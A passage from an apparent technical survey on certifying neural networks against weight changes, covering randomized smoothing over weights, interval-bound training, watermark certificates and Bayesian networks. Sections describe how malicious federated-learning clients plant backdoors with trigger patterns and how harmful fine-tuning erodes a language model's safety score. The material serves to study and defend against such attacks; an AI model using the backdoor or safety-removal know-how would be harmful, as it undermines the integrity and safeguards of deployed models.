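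### One weight change for all inputs

Even an exact certificate can understate how well a model withstands a change in its weights. Each image's certificate is based on the weight change that is worst for that image, but a deployed model processes every image with the same changed weights.

If every image must survive every permitted weight change, checking all changes for each image gives the same result as checking all images for each change. The two approaches can differ only in the number of failures they count. If some images lack certificates, there may be no single weight change that makes them all fail.

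Suppose a classifier gives class A the logit vx and class B the constant logit 1. With the trained weight v = 1, it correctly classifies the input 2 as A and the input 0.5 as B. The first prediction fails once v falls to 0.5, and the second once v rises to 2. If v can change by up to 1 (ε = 1), neither input can have a certificate, so the certified accuracy is zero. But v cannot be at most 0.5 and at least 2 at the same time, so at least one prediction stays correct, and the lowest accuracy under any single change to v is 50%.

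The same conflict arises between classes in the last layer of a digit classifier. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so for an image of a three whose closest rival is eight, the worst change lowers every weight into the logit for three by ε and raises every weight into the logit for eight by ε. This change is the worst one for all threes with that rival, so certifying them separately doesn't make the result more conservative. But for every eight, the same change raises the margin over three by 2ε‖a‖₁, where a is the vector of activations entering the last layer. Certificates for threes and eights may therefore guard against opposite changes.

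Evans and Tanner's theorem for several inputs shows how much larger a weight change can have to be when the same change must work for every input. Suppose two inputs produce the activation vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), which feed the same unit. If the unit's sum must fall by 1 for the first input and rise by 1 for the second, separate weight changes need Euclidean lengths of 1 and about 0.995. A single change that does both must be (−1, 20), which has a length of about 20. If both sums must fall by 1, the change (−1, 0) is enough.

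When many images have linearly independent activation vectors, which a wide layer makes possible, a single weight change can change the layer's output by a chosen amount for each image. That weight change may still have to be far larger than the tolerance of any single image. The share of certified images is a valid lower limit on accuracy after any permitted change, but the true worst accuracy may therefore be higher. An attack that looks for one change to damage a whole test set may leave more images correct than the certificates guarantee, even if every certificate is exact.

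A tighter guarantee would have to analyse several images together and use the same weight changes for all of them. ModelStar's compact form for fully connected layers cannot do this because it merges all the changes in each row of the weight matrix into one coefficient per image, which does not show which weights changed. The original star set keeps this information by giving each weight its own direction, but it would again need 802,816 directions for the first layer of the MNIST network.

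## Can random noise on the weights yield a guarantee?

The methods described so far follow a weight change through the network layer by layer, and their bounds usually loosen along the way. Randomized smoothing doesn't need this layer-by-layer analysis. It adds random noise to all the weights, runs the altered network on the input, and repeats this many times. The class that the noisy copies predict most often becomes the prediction, and the size of its majority determines a certified radius.

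Cohen and others derived this radius for noisy inputs in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalized the argument to any function with two possible values and any noise distribution, so the noise can be added to the weights instead of the inputs.

### From a majority to a radius

Let θ be the vector of all trained weights, and let G be a vector of the same length whose entries are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For a fixed input, let p be the probability that the network with weights θ + G predicts class c. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier predicts c.

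Suppose the weights change by δ, so that the noisy copies centre on θ + δ. How far p falls depends on which weight settings make the network predict c, and the certificate must hold for the worst arrangement consistent with p. In that arrangement, the network predicts another class at the settings whose probability grows by the largest factor when the centre moves. For two Gaussians of equal spread, this factor depends only on how far a setting lies in the direction of δ, so the harmful settings fill a half-space, which is everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the same geometry for inputs and notes that the certificate depends on the classifier only through p.

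The rest of the calculation is one-dimensional. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from θ, because a fraction p of the copies must fall short of it. After the change, the fraction that still falls short is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

where the 2-norm ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weight change. This stays above one half as long as

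‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

Cullen and colleagues give the version (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_c) − Φ⁻¹(p_j)), which also uses p_j, the share of the votes that go to the runner-up j. The two versions agree if j receives every vote that c does not.

On the example network, the radius is almost exactly right. If all three weights of the first two layers receive noise with σ = 0.1, class A loses almost only when B's second-layer weight exceeds A's. Their difference has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.141, so p is about 0.9998 and the radius is about 0.354. The smallest change to the second layer that produces a tie has the same length, as Evans and Tanner's theorem showed. The radius is this accurate because the weight settings that make A lose form a half-space, apart from a negligible part.

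The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a user has to deploy that classifier to benefit from it. For a given input, the original network could predict class B in a thin slice of weight space that contains its trained weights, and class A everywhere else. The smoothed classifier would then have a large certified radius for A, although the original network predicts B.

### How many noisy copies does it take?

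Nobody can compute p exactly for a realistic network, so a program tests n noisy copies and uses a lower confidence limit on p in the formula. If all n copies predict c, the exact limit at confidence 1 − α is α^(1/n), because with a smaller p, the probability of all n copies predicting c would be below α. The table uses α = 0.001, or 99.9% confidence.

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower limit on p | Certified radius |
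|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

The number of copies needed doesn't depend on the number of weights. But using a thousand times as many copies makes the largest possible radius only about two and a half times as large. Disagreement among the copies reduces that radius further.

The remaining 0.1% is the risk that the random draw was unrepresentative and the certificate is false. This risk applies to each input separately, so the expected number of false certificates among 5,000 images tested at this level is at most five. The interval and linear methods do not have this risk.

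### A large network and a small radius

Suppose σ is 0.01 and the lower limit on p is 0.99, which takes at least 688 copies at 99.9% confidence. The radius is then 0.01 × 2.326, or about 0.0233. This is a budget for all the weights together. In the MNIST network with 1,591,808 weights, a change of equal size in every weight uses up the budget at

0.0233 / √1,591,808 ≈ 0.000018

per weight. The noise itself moves each weight by about 0.01, and its total length is typically 12.6, about 540 times the radius. Harmless random changes are therefore much longer than the changes that the certificate covers, because they rarely line up with a harmful direction.

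A 2-norm guarantee is more useful than a per-weight one when a change is concentrated in few weights. A 2-norm bound of 0.0233 allows a single weight to move by 0.0233, or 100 weights by 0.0023 each. Suppose another method certified the same network for changes of up to ε = 0.0001 in every weight. The 2-norm guarantee would allow a larger change per weight if fewer than about 54,000 weights moved, all by the same amount. It also suits changes whose 2-norm is known but whose distribution over the weights is not, such as a few steps of further training.

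The radius grows in proportion to σ, provided the noisy copies still agree. More noise also makes them disagree more often, so the networks with large radii are usually ones trained to tolerate noise.

### Backdoors in federated learning

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) believed that *CRFL* was the first study of smoothing over parameters instead of inputs. Their setting is federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model on their own data and a server combines their updates. Malicious clients can plant a backdoor by adding a pattern to some training samples and giving those samples a label of their choice, so that the finished model assigns that label to any input with the pattern.

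In each training round, the server shrinks the combined weight vector to a maximum length ρ if necessary and adds Gaussian noise to it. At the end it makes M noisy copies of the final model and takes their majority vote. The certificate limits the size of the pattern, measured by its 2-norm, and its proof has two stages. The first bounds how far the backdoor can move the distribution of the final noisy weights. The second shows that the vote survives any move whose Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, is at most

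−log(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²),

where p_A is the lower limit for the winning class and p_B the upper limit for the runner-up.

The second stage is itself a weight certificate, because the divergence between two Gaussians with equal spread and means that differ by δ is ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²). Xie and colleagues used 1,000 copies with σ = 0.01 and α = 0.001. They computed confidence limits on the vote shares with Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts about 0.059 from the winner's share and adds the same amount to the runner-up's. With these limits, even a unanimous vote gives a weight radius of only 0.0123. The Gaussian formula would give 0.0157 from the same limits and 0.0246 from the exact confidence limit for a unanimous vote.

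Xie and colleagues tested logistic regression, which has a single linear layer, on MNIST, on EMNIST (a larger collection of handwritten characters) and on loan records. They certified 5,000 MNIST images and 10,000 samples from each of the other two datasets. More training noise gave larger certified radii but lower accuracy. For a given vote, the certified radius is inversely proportional to the number of identical attackers, the share of samples they poison and the factor by which they scale up their updates.

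The same 1,000 copies were used for every test sample, whereas input smoothing needs fresh noise for each one. Reusing them saves work, but an unlucky set of copies can affect many certificates at once.

The proof requires a convex loss, which rules out ordinary multi-layer networks. The experiments also use a constant derived for samples whose labels stay the same, so these certificates cover the added pattern but not the relabelling that a backdoor normally involves.

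According to the theorem, each clean round after the attack multiplies the bound on the divergence by 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1, where σ is now the training noise, so the radius should grow without limit as training continues. In the experiments the largest radius did not grow, which Xie and colleagues attribute to numerical rounding. But at ρ/σ = 10 the factor differs from 1 by only about 10⁻²³, so exact arithmetic would hardly help. At ρ/σ = 2 the factor is 0.954, and 100 clean rounds increase the radius tenfold. At that ratio, however, the noise added to the 7,840 weights of an MNIST model would be about 44 times as long as the weight vector.

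In an independent test, *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) attacked CRFL with a backdoor method called F3BA. CRFL stopped the attack once the noise was large enough for the radius to cover the trigger, but accuracy fell sharply. More recent work adds noise to the training data instead of the weights. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) combines random subsets of the data, noisy features and flipped labels, and must train thousands of models to estimate the vote.

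### Watermarks that survive small changes

A company that fears theft of its model can train it to give unusual answers to a secret set of images, called the trigger set. A suspect model that gives the same answers is probably a copy. The thief may try to remove this watermark by training the copy further. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, certified that the watermark survives any weight change up to a given 2-norm.

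Smoothing can also be applied to a watermarked model's accuracy on the trigger set instead of a single prediction. The owner adds noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the suspect model's weights, measures each copy's trigger-set accuracy and takes the median. After any change to the weights shorter than r, the median is at least the Φ(−r/σ) quantile of the accuracies before the change. For r = σ, this is the 16th percentile, so about 84% of the noisy copies had at least the certified accuracy before the change.

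Bansal and colleagues certified ResNet-18, a standard image network, using 10,000 noisy copies of the network. During training, they averaged the trigger-set gradients over 100 noise draws at each of 20 noise levels up to σ = 1. They cite an exact method, based on mixed-integer programs, that could handle only an MNIST network with 150 hidden units.

The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 images with superimposed text. The last column comes from a 40-step gradient attack designed to lower a CIFAR-10 model's ordinary accuracy.

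| 2-norm of weight change | Certified trigger-set accuracy, σ = 1 | Certified trigger-set accuracy, σ = 1.2 | Test accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% | 100% | 80.5% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 100% | 76.2% |
| 1.0 | 51% | 98% | 67.1% |
| 1.2 | 5% | 74% | 56.1% |
| 1.4 | 0% | 24% | 32.0% |

The watermark with σ = 1 reduced test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 86.0%, and σ = 1.2 reduced it to 84.2%. With the same settings, training failed at σ = 1.5.

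These radii are small compared with the changes a thief would make. One epoch of fine-tuning (a single pass through the training data) moved the CIFAR-10 weights by 2.85 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and by 19.9 at 0.001. A certificate that covers such changes needs a radius well above 1.8. Bansal and colleagues argue that radii above 1.8 are meaningless, because the gradient attack at that distance left a model with 8.4% accuracy, no better than an untrained one. But that attack searched for the most damaging direction, while a thief wants to keep the model useful. Several fine-tuning attacks in their appendix even improved test accuracy.

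The watermark often survived weight changes far beyond its certified radius, though not always in the ordinary network, which has no noise added to its weights. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at the lower learning rate, the smoothed trigger-set accuracy was still 100%, but the ordinary network's was only 9.4%, compared with 17.2% for a watermark trained without noise. One attack in the appendix had the opposite effect, reducing the smoothed accuracy to zero in 32 seconds while leaving the ordinary network's at 100%. Distillation (training the copy to imitate the original's answers) with added regularisation removed the smoothed watermark on all three datasets tested.

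The smoothed check also requires access to the suspect model's weights. *Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks* (2024) points out that the rival methods it tested, including this one, either change how the model is trained or make it require a lot of computation to run. *Cert-LAS* (2026) argues that weight-smoothing certificates for small classifiers do not transfer directly to text-to-image models, and develops a version for them with noise adapted to each layer.

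### A language model with seven billion weights

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, used weight smoothing on benchmark scores between 0 and 1 for Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. If the average score under noise is s, the average after a weight change of length r is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − r/σ), by the same half-space argument as before. For safety on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, they drew 100,000 samples and obtained a lower limit of 0.9 at 99% confidence.

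They put the guaranteed radius at 0.01, which is too small to cover any of the fine-tuning changes they compare it with. A short run on harmful examples moved the weights by 0.071. Training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, moved them by 0.25 or 3.14, depending on the learning rate. An official fine-tuned version of the model is 152 away from the original.

The radius is uncertain because the paper gives σ as 0.003 in the main text and 0.03 in an appendix. With s = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed safety score at a distance of 0.01 is only about 0.02. With σ = 0.03, the guaranteed score is 0.83 at that distance but falls to 0.14 at the distance of the harmful run. With either value, the theorem guarantees little about real fine-tuning.

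Chen and colleagues also compare the distances with 251, the typical length of the noise at σ = 0.003, and conclude that common fine-tuning stays within the region where the model keeps its abilities. Most of the distances in their table are below 251, but a change shorter than that can still be unsafe, since safety collapsed quickly along the direction of the harmful run. They recommend running a single noisy copy in practice and support this with a theorem that assumes the score changes gradually with the weights. A score that counts correct answers can jump, so the theorem doesn't justify running only one copy.

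### Networks whose weights are already random

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one trained value for each, so the noise is part of the model. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), Wicker and others compute a lower bound on the probability that a network drawn from this distribution is safe, meaning that it meets a given requirement for every input in a chosen set. They propagate boxes of weight values through the network with interval or linear bounds, keep non-overlapping boxes in which every network is safe, and add up their probabilities.

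Suppose the first weight of the example network is Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. Interval arithmetic certifies the box from 4/3 to 8/3, and the weight falls in that box with probability 81.8%. It also certifies the neighbouring boxes from 2/3 to 4/3 and from 8/3 to 16/3. Together, the three boxes give a lower bound of 99.6% on the probability that the certified property holds. The true probability is 99.997%.

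This bound is proven with certainty, but some of the networks may still be unsafe. Smoothing covers every weight change within its radius, though its certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

Boxes also have to be wider in high dimensions. If 1,591,808 weights vary independently, a single box must extend about five standard deviations either side of the mean in every weight to contain half the probability. The method therefore works best when the distribution is narrow compared with the changes the bounds can certify. Wicker and others report computing non-trivial bounds for networks with millions of weights within a few minutes. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) derives lower bounds that are provably tighter than those of earlier sampling-based methods.

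*Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) presents an older alternative that doesn't use boxes. It draws networks from the distribution and checks each with a verifier for fixed weights. The share that passes is an estimate of the probability of safety. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,060 networks are enough to estimate this probability to within 0.05 at 99% confidence, however many weights each network has.

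## How are the bounds used in training?

A certified radius depends on both the network and the bounding method, so developers can enlarge it by choosing weights that make the bounds tight. The most direct way is to include the bounds in the training loss, as Gowal and colleagues did for altered inputs. Interval bounds can be quite weak for an ordinary network, but training with a suitable loss and schedule makes them tight. The same procedure can be applied to altered weights with few changes.

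### One training step

Ordinary training computes the logits for a batch of images, measures the error with a loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual loss is the cross-entropy,

L = log(1 + Σ exp(f_j − f_c)), with j running over all classes except c,

where c is the true class. It is close to zero if the true class leads by a wide margin, and it grows as rivals catch up. A step of IBP training over weights uses this loss twice:

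1. Replace each weight W with the interval from W − ε to W + ε, where W is its current value.
2. Carry the intervals through the network with the interval product for uncertain weights. This gives a lower and an upper bound on every logit.
3. Combine the lower bound for the true class with the upper bounds for all the other classes.
4. Compute the cross-entropy on these worst-case logits.
5. Mix the result with the ordinary loss and update the weights.

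The cross-entropy decreases with the true class's logit and increases with every other logit, so the worst-case loss in step 4 is at least as high as the loss of any network in the perturbation set. If this worst-case loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the true class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound, and the image is certified.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, give the mixture that Gowal and colleagues introduced as

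κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss).

During training, κ falls from 1 to 0 while ε rises gradually to its final value. This originally took hundreds of epochs. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with altered inputs, for example, Xu and colleagues trained normally for 200 epochs and then raised ε over the next 800, ending with a value 10% larger than the one they used for testing.

### What the interval loss does to the weights

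Suppose that only the first weight of the example network, w, is uncertain, and call the second-layer weights a for class A and b for class B. As long as a and b are not negative and ε is below w, the interval bound on the margin is

a(w − ε) − b(w + ε) = (a − b)w − ε(a + b).

This is the margin at the trained weights minus ε times the sum of the second-layer weights. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and w = 2, it is 1 − 1.5ε, as before. The term ε(a + b) penalizes large second-layer weights, so training tends to shrink them unless their size increases the margin enough to offset the penalty.

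In ordinary training, raising a and lowering b have equal effects on the margin. With interval bounds at ε = 1, the margin rises by 1 for each unit added to a and by 3 for each unit taken from b, so IBP training lowers b three times as fast as it raises a. If b reaches zero, the logit of B is zero for every permitted w, and the bound can no longer use different values of w for the two logits. The bound is then 2 − ε, which is exact, and the certified radius is 2.

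A single step shows the effect. With ε = 1, κ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1 (the factor that scales each step), a rises to 1.06, b falls to 0.38 and w rises to 2.02. The certified radius grows from 0.67 to 0.95, but the true tolerance, which equals w, grows only from 2 to 2.02, so nearly all of the improvement comes from tighter interval bounds.

Xu and colleagues report a similar effect in a larger model, again with altered inputs. They trained a Transformer to classify the sentiment of sentences and allowed up to six words to change to synonyms. After ordinary training, the model classified 82.0% of the original sentences correctly. IBP certified only 0.6%, but a tighter method certified 38.7%. After IBP training, accuracy was 78.4% and IBP certified 76.6%. The tighter method's result shows that many predictions were already robust before IBP training, so at least half of the increase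 in IBP's certified share came from tighter bounds.

If the second-layer weights can also change, setting b to zero no longer makes the bound exact, since b can rise to ε. The interval bound becomes 2 − 5ε and the certified radius is 0.4, while the true tolerance is 0.5. To make the bound exact at a given ε, training must push b to −ε or lower, so that B's unit stays off for every permitted weight setting.

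The example also shows why ε should start small. Suppose that only w is uncertain and training begins with ε = 3. The first unit's output then lies between 0 and 5, so the lowest value of A is 0 and the highest value of B is 2.5. Raising w would increase only the value for B, so the interval loss lowers w and b and leaves a unchanged. Once b reaches zero, both bounds are zero and training stops making progress. With a small ε, the interval margin increases with w, so training raises w and the true tolerance grows with it. Keeping some of the ordinary loss in the mixture also helps, because that loss still falls as w rises.

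### The perturbation set moves with the weights

The set of perturbed weights surrounds the current weights, so it moves with every training step, whereas a set of perturbed inputs stays fixed around its training image. A bound from an earlier step may not cover the final network, so a developer has to compute the certificates again after training.

Tsai and colleagues point out that weight perturbations complicate the usual min-max approach, because training minimises the loss over the same weights that an inner search perturbs to maximise it. An upper bound on the worst-case loss replaces the inner search. In IBP, both ends of each weight interval move with the weight, so a program can differentiate this bound with respect to W in the ordinary way.

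Weights also offer an escape that inputs do not. In the example network, the certified radius for the first weight is

w(a − b)/(a + b).

Doubling w doubles both this radius and the true tolerance, but the network still tolerates the same percentage change in w. Training against a fixed ε can therefore succeed partly by making the perturbed weights larger. This improves robustness to changes of a fixed size, but not to changes that grow in proportion to the weights.

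### Would tighter bounds give better training?

According to Tsai and colleagues, Weng and colleagues showed in 2020 that networks keep more of their accuracy after rounding to fewer bits if training accounts for sensitivity to weight changes. Tsai and colleagues say developers could also use the 2020 certification bound with IBP to train robust networks, but this would require an extra optimisation routine and more computation. If that routine is the bisection, training doesn't need it, because bisection finds the largest certifiable ε, while each training step uses an ε that the schedule has already fixed.

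For altered inputs, training with tighter bounds does not generally produce better networks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report that training with linear relaxations consistently gives worse results than training with IBP, which gives looser bounds. They cite two explanations from earlier work: tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise, and training with IBP tightens the network's bounds, while training with other relaxations does not.

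The second explanation fits the example network. For a change in the first weight, linear relaxation gives the exact smallest margin, (a − b)(w − ε). Raising a or lowering b by the same amount increases this margin equally, so minimizing the loss does not specifically drive b to zero, and the interval bounds stay loose.

Tighter bounds can still help during part of training. Xu and colleagues used IBP for the hidden layers and a backward linear calculation for the output, then gradually switched to pure IBP. For altered inputs on CIFAR-10, this reduced the share of images without a certificate from 69.56% to 66.62% in one convolutional network, and the ordinary error from 57.95% to 53.71%. It is an open question whether the same mixture would help against weight changes, since an uncertain weight loosens both kinds of bound in ways that an uncertain input does not.

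### A loss built from the norm-product bound

Tsai and colleagues put their own formula into the loss instead of intervals. For each training image they minimise

L + λ · max η_j + μ · Σ (Rₘ + Cₘ).

L is the ordinary loss, and η_j is the most the margin over rival j can fall under the multi-layer norm-product bound. Rₘ and Cₘ are the largest row sum and the largest column sum of absolute weights in layer m. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the robustness term, and μ sets the strength of the norm term.

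With λ = 1, the sum of the first two terms is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the cross-entropy never grows by more than the largest fall in the margin. When several layers change, this requires the correction to the multi-layer theorem described earlier. The bound is looser than the interval version because it adds the whole fall to the loss instead of subtracting it from the margin before computing the loss. The values below are for the example network with an uncertain first weight and ε = 1.

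| Quantity | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Loss at the trained weights | 0.31 |
| True worst-case loss | 0.47 |
| Interval bound | 0.97 |
| Loss plus norm-product error | 2.31 |

The norm-product error also pushes the weights in a different direction. In the example it equals 2ε · max(a, b), so it penalises only a, the weight that supports the correct class, and lowering b doesn't reduce it. With λ = 1, ε = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, one step reduces a to 0.85 and the margin from 1 to 0.82. The step reduces even the radius that the norm-product bound certifies, from 0.5 to 0.48.

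A small λ or ε avoids this, and Tsai and colleagues use both. They explain that only small perturbations are practical in training because the error grows so quickly through the layers. Their best MNIST network was trained with λ = 0.0125 and ε = 0.01. If only one layer changes, η is proportional to ε, so this penalty equals the penalty with λ = 1 and ε = 0.000125. Their experiments perturb all layers, which makes η grow faster than ε, so the equivalent ε is higher, though still below 0.01. The training loss is therefore not an upper bound on the worst-case loss at ε = 0.01.

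### The generalization theorem

The norm term comes from a theorem about how well robustness on the training images carries over to new ones. The theorem covers changes of up to ε in a single layer. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training images,

robust error on new images ≤ R_n + (C₁ + C₂)/γ + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

The robust error is the probability that some permitted weight change causes a new image to be misclassified. R_n is the share of training images whose margin is at most a chosen amount γ above a norm-product estimate of the damage. C₁ measures the network's complexity in the ordinary setting, without weight perturbations. C₂ is the term added for robustness, and it grows with ε, the size of the images and the product of the matrix norms. Large norms can therefore widen the gap between training and test performance, which is why training penalises them.

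Tsai and colleagues call the bound non-vacuous because, in networks trained with their loss, the norm products in such bounds fall as the training set grows. But a bound on an error rate is usually called vacuous if it exceeds 1, and this one always does for their MNIST networks. Shrinking the weights doesn't help, because it lowers both C₁ and the margins, so γ has to be smaller too. For a four-layer network with 784 inputs and 1,000 training images of equal Euclidean length, C₁/γ exceeds 500 whenever R_n is below 1, and with 60,000 images it still exceeds 100. The theorem gives a reason to keep the norms small, but it doesn't predict the error rate.

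### How the trained networks fare under attack

Tsai and colleagues tested the loss on MNIST with four fully connected layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 units. They trained for 20 epochs and attacked the finished networks with 200 steps of weight PGD. Accuracy improved with either the robustness term or the norm term alone, and it improved most with both, at λ = 0.0125 and μ = 0.045. Over all the attack sizes they tested, the area under this network's accuracy curve was about twice the standard network's.

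The paper's appendix gives accuracies for several attack sizes. It also includes adversarial weight training, which runs the weight PGD attack during training and minimises the loss at the attacked weights.

| Largest weight change in attack | Standard training | Loss of Tsai and colleagues | Adversarial weight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.32% | 80.3% | 10% |
| 0.005 | 19.01% | 50.2% | 12% |
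| 0.01 | 9.74% | 39.83% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 8.92% | 39.57% | 12% |

These figures are only upper limits on the worst-case accuracy. With the new loss, accuracy barely changes between perturbation sizes of 0.008 and 0.02, although the larger perturbation set contains many more weight settings. The network may be that stable, or the attack may have missed more damaging weights in the larger set. Certified accuracies would give a lower limit, and Tsai and colleagues could have computed them from their theorem, but they report only accuracy under attack.

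The CIFAR-10 experiments used a network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. Robustness improved, but ordinary accuracy clearly fell. The three networks below with a positive λ also used μ = 0.0001.

| λ | No attack | Changes up to 0.001 | Changes up to 0.0017 | Changes up to 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 58.73% | 13.08% | 10.01% | 10% |
| 0.0004 | 51.1% | 33.9% | 19.71% | 11.58% |
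| 0.0005 | 42.71% | 38.68% | 22.09% | 11.5% |
| 0.0006 | 38.17% | 30.21% | 23.25% | 17.55% |

Robust training also reduced the accuracy lost to rounding. When Tsai and colleagues rounded the weights of their MNIST networks to 2 bits, the standard network lost 85.14 percentage points of accuracy and the robust one lost 28.71. The robust network's weights were also more concentrated around zero, as expected with a loss that penalises row and column sums.

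The evidence for the norm term is weaker. In experiments with 1,000 training images, a suitable μ raised accuracy under an attack of size 0.001 from 67.93% to 75.10%, but replacing the term with an ordinary penalty on squared weights gave 74.72%. At moderate strengths, that penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, although Tsai and colleagues conclude that only their term both narrows the gap and improves robustness.

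The runs vary too much to tell such results apart. At μ = 0 the choice of penalty makes no difference, so three appendix tables should report results for the same training loss. Yet for a training ε of 0.05, they give accuracies of 67.95%, 38.34% and 65.78% under the same attack. The paper does not report variation over repeated runs. The CIFAR-10 result is more convincing because all five networks trained with the new loss beat the standard one by at least 17 points at an attack size of 0.001.

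### Training against an attack

Developers can also train a network on the loss at a weight change found by an attack. This can make the network more robust in practice, but that loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas IBP training minimises an upper bound.

In the MNIST table, adversarial weight training reached only 10% to 14% accuracy at every attack size Tsai and colleagues tried, close to what guessing among ten digits would give. They take this as evidence that applying weight PGD directly in training is ineffective. But an accuracy of 10% under the mildest attack suggests that this training run collapsed, and it doesn't rule out other versions of the method.

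One such version addresses analogue and neuromorphic chips, which could run neural networks with little energy. Manufacturing variation and device physics alter the parameters on each chip, and calibrating every chip or training a separate network for it is expensive. *Network insensitivity to parameter noise via adversarial regularization* (2021) therefore attacks the parameters during training, so that one network can work on many chips. It calls a network robust if its output for a given input does not change when the parameters do. A certificate has a similar requirement, but this method searches for harmful changes and doesn't prove that none remain. The final version of the paper appeared as *Network Insensitivity to Parameter Noise via Parameter Attack During Training*.

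*Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* uses a related method, which estimates from gradients the largest change in the loss that corrupted parameters can cause. The gradient estimate is far more effective at finding damaging changes than random corruption, which rarely comes near the worst case. The paper uses this estimate in a method called adversarial corruption-resistant training. The estimate is not an upper bound over the whole perturbation set, because a gradient describes the loss only near the current weights.

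The best-known method of this kind, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), alters both the inputs and the weights during training to make a network more robust to altered inputs rather than altered weights. Szász (2024), in *Neurális hálózatok paraméterrobusztussága* ("The parameter robustness of neural networks"), argues that AWP strongly underestimates the worst case and so gives too little protection against attacks on the parameters. He proposes a certified training algorithm instead, and reports that it made networks more resistant to such attacks in many cases. The abstract gives no figures.

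Slides from Continental (2024) describe tests of what appears to be the same method, under the name APP, with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. APP flattened the loss around the trained weights more than AWP did, so nearby weights gave more similar losses. A variant that narrows the radius of the perturbation set improved accuracy on ordinary and attacked inputs, while the variant without narrowing improved resistance to parameter attacks. Resistance to an attack is an empirical result, even when the training loss contains a certified bound.

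### A certified bound on the training loss

Xu and colleagues used a sound bound over the weights as a training loss, for a purpose other than defence. Some researchers believe that networks generalize better if the loss stays low around the trained weights. To test this, Xu and colleagues minimised an upper bound on the loss over all weight vectors within a 2-norm distance ε of the current one:

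L(θ + Δ) ≤ L(θ) + C(θ) for every Δ with ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

Here θ is the current weight vector, and C(θ) comes from the linear relaxation that treats weights as inputs. If the right-hand side is close to zero, the loss on the training images is guaranteed to be close to zero throughout the set.

Xu and colleagues used the three-layer network with 64, 64 and 10 units and raised ε linearly to 0.1. At that value, if all 50,176 weights in the first layer change equally, each can move by only about 0.00045. They trained on 1% or 10% of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with batches containing 1%, 10% or all of the chosen images, and measured accuracy on the full test sets.

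Networks trained with the certified bound tended to be more accurate than those trained with ordinary cross-entropy, especially with very large batches. Xu and colleagues take this as some evidence that flatness helps, but they cannot rule out that side effects of the new loss explain the gain. For instance, the loss may have helped by shrinking the weights, as it does in the example network, since penalizing weight size can improve generalization by itself. Higher accuracy with unaltered weights also does not measure robustness to weight perturbations.

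Xu and colleagues also define a certified measure for comparing flatness between networks. It is the upper bound on the loss near the trained weights minus the loss at those weights. They set the radius for each layer to 1% of the 2-norm of its weights, which removes the advantage that larger weights would give a network under a fixed ε.

### What does certified training cost in accuracy?

The best evidence on this question concerns altered inputs rather than altered weights. According to Kaulen and colleagues, networks from certified training generally perform far worse on unaltered data than ordinary networks do. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the better network classified only 46% of the unaltered images correctly. It had certificates for 33% of the images, covering changes to each pixel of up to 8/255 of its range.

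How much ordinary accuracy is lost in certified training depends on the settings. Kaulen and colleagues criticise reporting a single configuration for each method, because a developer can usually give up some ordinary accuracy to gain certified accuracy. They searched automatically for the settings that give the best available combinations of the two, and improved on many published configurations, which had been poorly tuned. They also found less progress between methods than earlier papers had claimed, particularly for large perturbations.

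Recent methods lose less ordinary accuracy by not training on an upper bound alone. SABR uses an attack to choose the centre of a smaller box inside the perturbation set, and propagates only that box through the network. MTL-IBP mixes the IBP loss with the loss at an attacked input. In the comparison by Kaulen and colleagues, neither method was best everywhere, but SABR generally did better where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger certified results.

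Melis and colleagues combine the IBP loss with distillation. They first train a teacher network against attacks, then train a new network to match, on the attacked image, the class probabilities the teacher gives for the unaltered image. This raised certified accuracy by up to 5.40 percentage points compared with distilling the teacher's internal features.

The losses of these newer methods may lie below the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not guarantee robustness. The certificates remain valid because a sound verifier computes them separately for the finished network. For weight perturbations, a developer could likewise train with a small λ, an attack or a mixture of both, and then certify the result with any of the methods described earlier.

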